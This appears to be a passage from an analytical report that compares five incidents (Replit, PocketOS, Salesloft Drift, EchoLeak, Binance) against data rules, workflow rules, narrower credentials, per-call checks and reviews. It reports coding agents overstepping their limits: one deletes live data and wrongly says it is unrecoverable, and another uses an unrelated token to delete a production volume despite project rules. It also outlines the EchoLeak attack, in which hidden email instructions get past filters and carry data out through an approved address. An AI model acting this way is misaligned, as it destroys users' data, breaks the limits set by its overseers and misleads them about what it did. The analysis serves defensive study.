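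A data rule could also have prevented this deletion by letting the agent read the live tables but not delete from them. However, an agent that builds an app has to change its tables regularly, so it needs a second database to work in. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article saying that Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit, using Replit's own database. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback affects the entire "development environment", including database changes. This suggests that the live data and the work in progress were stored together. If they had been separate, giving the agent a credential for only the development copy would have protected the live records.

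It is harder to judge whether an earlier review would have stopped the incident. Lemkin could have found out on the first day that the agent could delete live data, but his only way to prevent that may have been to keep the data somewhere else.

The agent told him that nobody could undo the deletion. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly.

AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the second deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It then found a token for Railway, the company's cloud host, in a file unrelated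 to the task, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups, which were on the same volume. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

No rule about tables or rows would have stopped the deletion. The agent asked Railway to delete the volume, which is the disk underneath the database, so the request never reached the database, where those rules are applied.

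PocketOS and Railway disagree about the credential. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it covered the whole account. Crane complains that every Railway token has full authority, whatever its purpose. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, for one workspace or for one project and its environments, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

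Railway's reply addresses only part of the complaint. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A staging-only token would have protected the database but couldn't have managed the live service's domains. A token for the live project could have managed the domains, but it could probably still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed a token limited to domain operations. The closest option Abdelwahab lists is OAuth, which lets the user grant permissions one by one, but Railway designed it for third-party apps.

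A workflow rule would have stopped the deletion only if PocketOS had applied it to the commands themselves or the network addresses they could reach. No list of steps for a staging task would include deleting a volume, but the agent sent its request from the command line, which would have been permitted if the list covered only the names of Cursor's tools. Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion. Crane says the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

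He also quotes the agent's later explanation, which includes a list of the rules it broke and a statement that it guessed. The token and the request are better evidence of why the deletion happened. The explanation is weak evidence because the model produced it afterwards, in answer to an angry user's question.

Railway already had a control that would have made the deletion harmless. Volumes deleted in its dashboard were removed after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel before then. Deletions made through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay. This is probably the easiest fix in the five cases, and it works without anyone having to predict what an agent will do.

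An earlier review would probably also have stopped the deletion if the reviewer had tested the token. A search for stray keys would have found it, but a reviewer who knew it as the domain token might have left it in place. Trying to delete an empty test volume with the token would have shown within a minute that it could delete volumes. Crane says that if the company had known this, it would never have stored the token.

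### Tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies use on their websites. It connects to a customer's other systems, such as the sales database Salesforce, with OAuth tokens. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates of the thefts as 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves used the tokens in their own programs, so no model took part in the export. The case is still relevant because agents connect to company systems with the same kind of token.

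The tokens could read customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported text for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare, a network company among the victims, explains that customers sometimes paste keys or logs into support cases when asking for help. It searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens, but saw no suspicious use of them. Salesforce Ben reports that the thieves took the text of Cloudflare's cases in just over three minutes, and that the exposure was limited to those case records.

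This is the clearest case for an ordinary data rule. A chatbot that passes on sales enquiries has to create contacts and perhaps look some up, but it has no obvious need for the text of old support cases. If Cloudflare's chatbot didn't need that text, a rule hiding it from Drift would presumably have left the thieves with nothing of value at Cloudflare. A company that used Drift to answer support questions might not have been able to use the same rule. At other companies, the thieves would still have got names and contact details.

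A workflow rule inside the chatbot would have made no difference, since the thieves never used the chatbot. A limit in Salesforce on how many records one integration may export in an hour would have reduced the loss, as would a check on each call that refused unfamiliar programs or sudden bulk exports. That check would have had to be automatic, because staff would not have read an alert and acted on it within three minutes.

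The theft of Drift tokens provides something close to an experiment on restricting credentials. It affected more than 700 organizations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Okta also used Drift, and the thieves tried one of its tokens, which was as valid as the others. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that the attempts failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted that connection only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity products and has reason to publicize a success, but it found the attempts in its logs and matched them against the indicators that Google had published.

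Few companies had set that condition. CyberScoop, which spoke to Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, describes the work as manual, often laborious, and dependent on every supplier in the chain. A company with 60 connected applications needs 60 lists of addresses, and any of them can change.

The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say these tokens couldn't open accounts that a company hadn't connected to Drift, so the narrow grant kept the thieves out of everyone else's mail.

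Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection in the Salesloft Drift incident. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, months before the exports. Any short-lived tokens stolen then could have expired before the exports, but refresh tokens, which Salesloft also had to revoke when it cut off access on 20 August, could have renewed them.

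A company that reviewed its connected applications in July could have narrowed Drift's access, or removed Drift if nobody used it any more. It could also have searched its support cases for pasted keys, a step Google recommended only after the theft.

### An email that Copilot could act on

In June 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers a user's questions from the mail and files that the user can open. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to a user, and that Copilot could send private data out of the company when it later read the email, without the user clicking anything. Nobody is known to have been harmed. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, says that Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and the public vulnerability record (GCVE, 2025) lists its exploitation as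 "none".

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot follows strict permission models. The attack didn't need to break them, because the user was allowed to read everything that could leak. An ordinary data rule, or a narrower credential for each question, would only have reduced the amount of data at risk.

Information-flow control would probably have stopped it. The researchers complained that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data, and FIDES (Costa et al.) enforces a similar rule with labels. But this control would also have prevented the assistant from combining a supplier's email with the company's own files to draft a reply. Microsoft could have kept most of the assistant's usefulness by allowing the combination and then blocking any automatic outside requests.

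A list of permitted actions would not have stopped the leak. The user asked a question and Copilot answered it. The data left through a request that the software made automatically, which few people writing a workflow policy would think to list as an action.

Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links, and a list of approved web addresses. *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past the first two and then used an approved Microsoft address to carry the data out. The address check correctly identified the address as approved, but it could have stopped the leak only by tracing where the contents of the request came from.

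An access review would have found no permissions to remove, because Microsoft meant Copilot to read the user's mail and files. The flaw was found when someone tried to attack the product. A year later Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which records another flaw that could let injected commands disclose information. The entry is too short to show whether the two flaws had the same cause, but the second flaw is a reason to doubt that fixing one attack route at a time will be enough.

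### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes the exchange's account of the theft. In September a software engineer took part in a fake job interview and downloaded a malicious test assignment onto his work computer. On 20 October the intruders used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two developers who worked on its wallets. One developer's computer held a token that could deploy programs in containers. On 29 October the intruders used that developer's credentials while working from the other developer's computer, deployed a container and ran a script.

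*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script ran against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233.46 million XRP, and transfers of other currencies followed. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or roughly 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

Neither account explains whose identity the AI tool used or how it gave access to colleagues' computers. It may have had broad access of its own and used it for whoever was using the tool, which would make it a confused deputy. In that case, limiting the tool to the first engineer's own rights would have prevented the intruders from reaching those computers through it. Or it may only have helped the intruders find information that they then used in other ways, in which case narrower permissions would have mattered less. Binance has rebuilt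 the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't prove it.

Either way, closing one route might only have delayed thieves who had already spent months working on the theft. Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

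The deployment token mattered more. It gave permission to start a program, which in practice meant authority over the wallets, much as the invoice agent's draft becomes a payment overnight. A token that couldn't deploy programs that could reach the signing service might have stopped the theft. Requiring a second person to approve each such deployment might also have stopped it, if that person worked from a machine the intruders didn't control. Tying the token to its owner's computer would have helped less, because the intruders controlled that computer too.

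A workflow rule at the signing service looks like the best protection. It could have capped the total leaving the wallets each hour and held anything above that for approval, like the invoice company's daily limit. The service could have checked each transfer against the cap before signing it, so this is also a check on each call. The cap would have to be high to allow for busy days, and some customers would still wait for their withdrawals, but even a generous cap would have been far below $6.3 billion. The accounts of the incident don't describe the existing limits, though Binance says it has since strengthened the wallet service's risk controls. Rules about who may read which data would not have stopped the transfers, because the service itself signed them.

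Binance had two reasons for an earlier review. In June it discovered that one of the two wallet developers had installed malicious software, and it replaced his computer and credentials. By then the intruders had learned what he and his colleagues did. In October he again had a powerful token on his machine. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that the co-CEO, Yi He, said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to use AI. The article doesn't connect those permissions to the theft, so it doesn't show that reviewing them would have prevented it.

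### The verdicts compared

All entries are inferences except the one marked "observed".

| | Data rule | Workflow rule | Narrower credential | Check on each call | Earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | stopped, given a separate development database | stopped, if enforced outside the model | stopped, given a separate development database | stopped | unclear |
| PocketOS | no difference | stopped, if it covered the command line | stopped, if limited to domain operations | stopped, or made reversible | probably stopped |
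| Salesloft Drift | reduced; perhaps stopped at Cloudflare | no difference in the chatbot; reduced if Salesforce enforced it | stopped at Okta (observed) | reduced | reduced |
| EchoLeak | reduced by a read rule; probably stopped by information-flow control | no difference | reduced | stopped, if it tracked where the data came from | no difference |
| Binance | no difference | greatly reduced | perhaps stopped | greatly reduced, if it kept a running total | unclear |

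Data rules did best where the harm was disclosure, and workflow rules did best where it was an action. Both apply to Replit's deletion, because deleting a record is an action that also writes to data. Narrower credentials and checks on each call are the only controls that might have helped to some degree in every case. But the credential column makes narrower credentials look more effective than they are, because it groups together three different restrictions, by network address at Okta, by type of operation at PocketOS and by database at Replit. A company that had narrowed its tokens in one of these ways could still have suffered the other two incidents.

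Many of the entries are also conditional, usually on where the check runs. PocketOS and Lemkin both had the right rule, but only in words. Microsoft had a working address check that lacked one piece of information.

### Hindsight, thin records and missing backups

Allowing only rules that someone could have written beforehand removes only some of the hindsight, because a company could write thousands of equally reasonable rules and has time for a few dozen. Nobody at PocketOS had a particular reason to worry about the domain token that spring. The table also leaves out the burden each control places on normal work, which is considerable for information-flow control and address lists.

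Five cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, and these became public because they were large, embarrassing or interesting to researchers. When a control works, usually nobody hears about it. Okta's success is known only because the same thieves got into hundreds of other companies. Not all five cases involve an agent in the strict sense. The Drift thieves needed only the chatbot's tokens, and it is unclear whether Binance's tool chose its own steps.

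The people who know most about an incident also have an interest in how others see it. Crane and Railway each had customers to reassure, and the Replit story began as a series of posts by an upset user. First accounts can also be wrong. Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's report at first covered only the Salesforce connection, and Google added others two days later. During the first weekend of Crane's case, three months of bookings seemed lost for good, because he wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway then recovered the data from its own copies. The recovery took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)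 describes it as apparently complete.

Permissions were only one of several causes. Attackers got into Binance through a fake interview and malicious software, and Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys into support messages. In both deletions, the severity depended on whether the data could be recovered. With a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes, PocketOS could have lost perhaps an hour, even with its overly powerful token. Backups and delays only help with reversible changes, though. Cloudflare could replace the 104 exposed tokens, but it could not undo the theft of its customers' messages.
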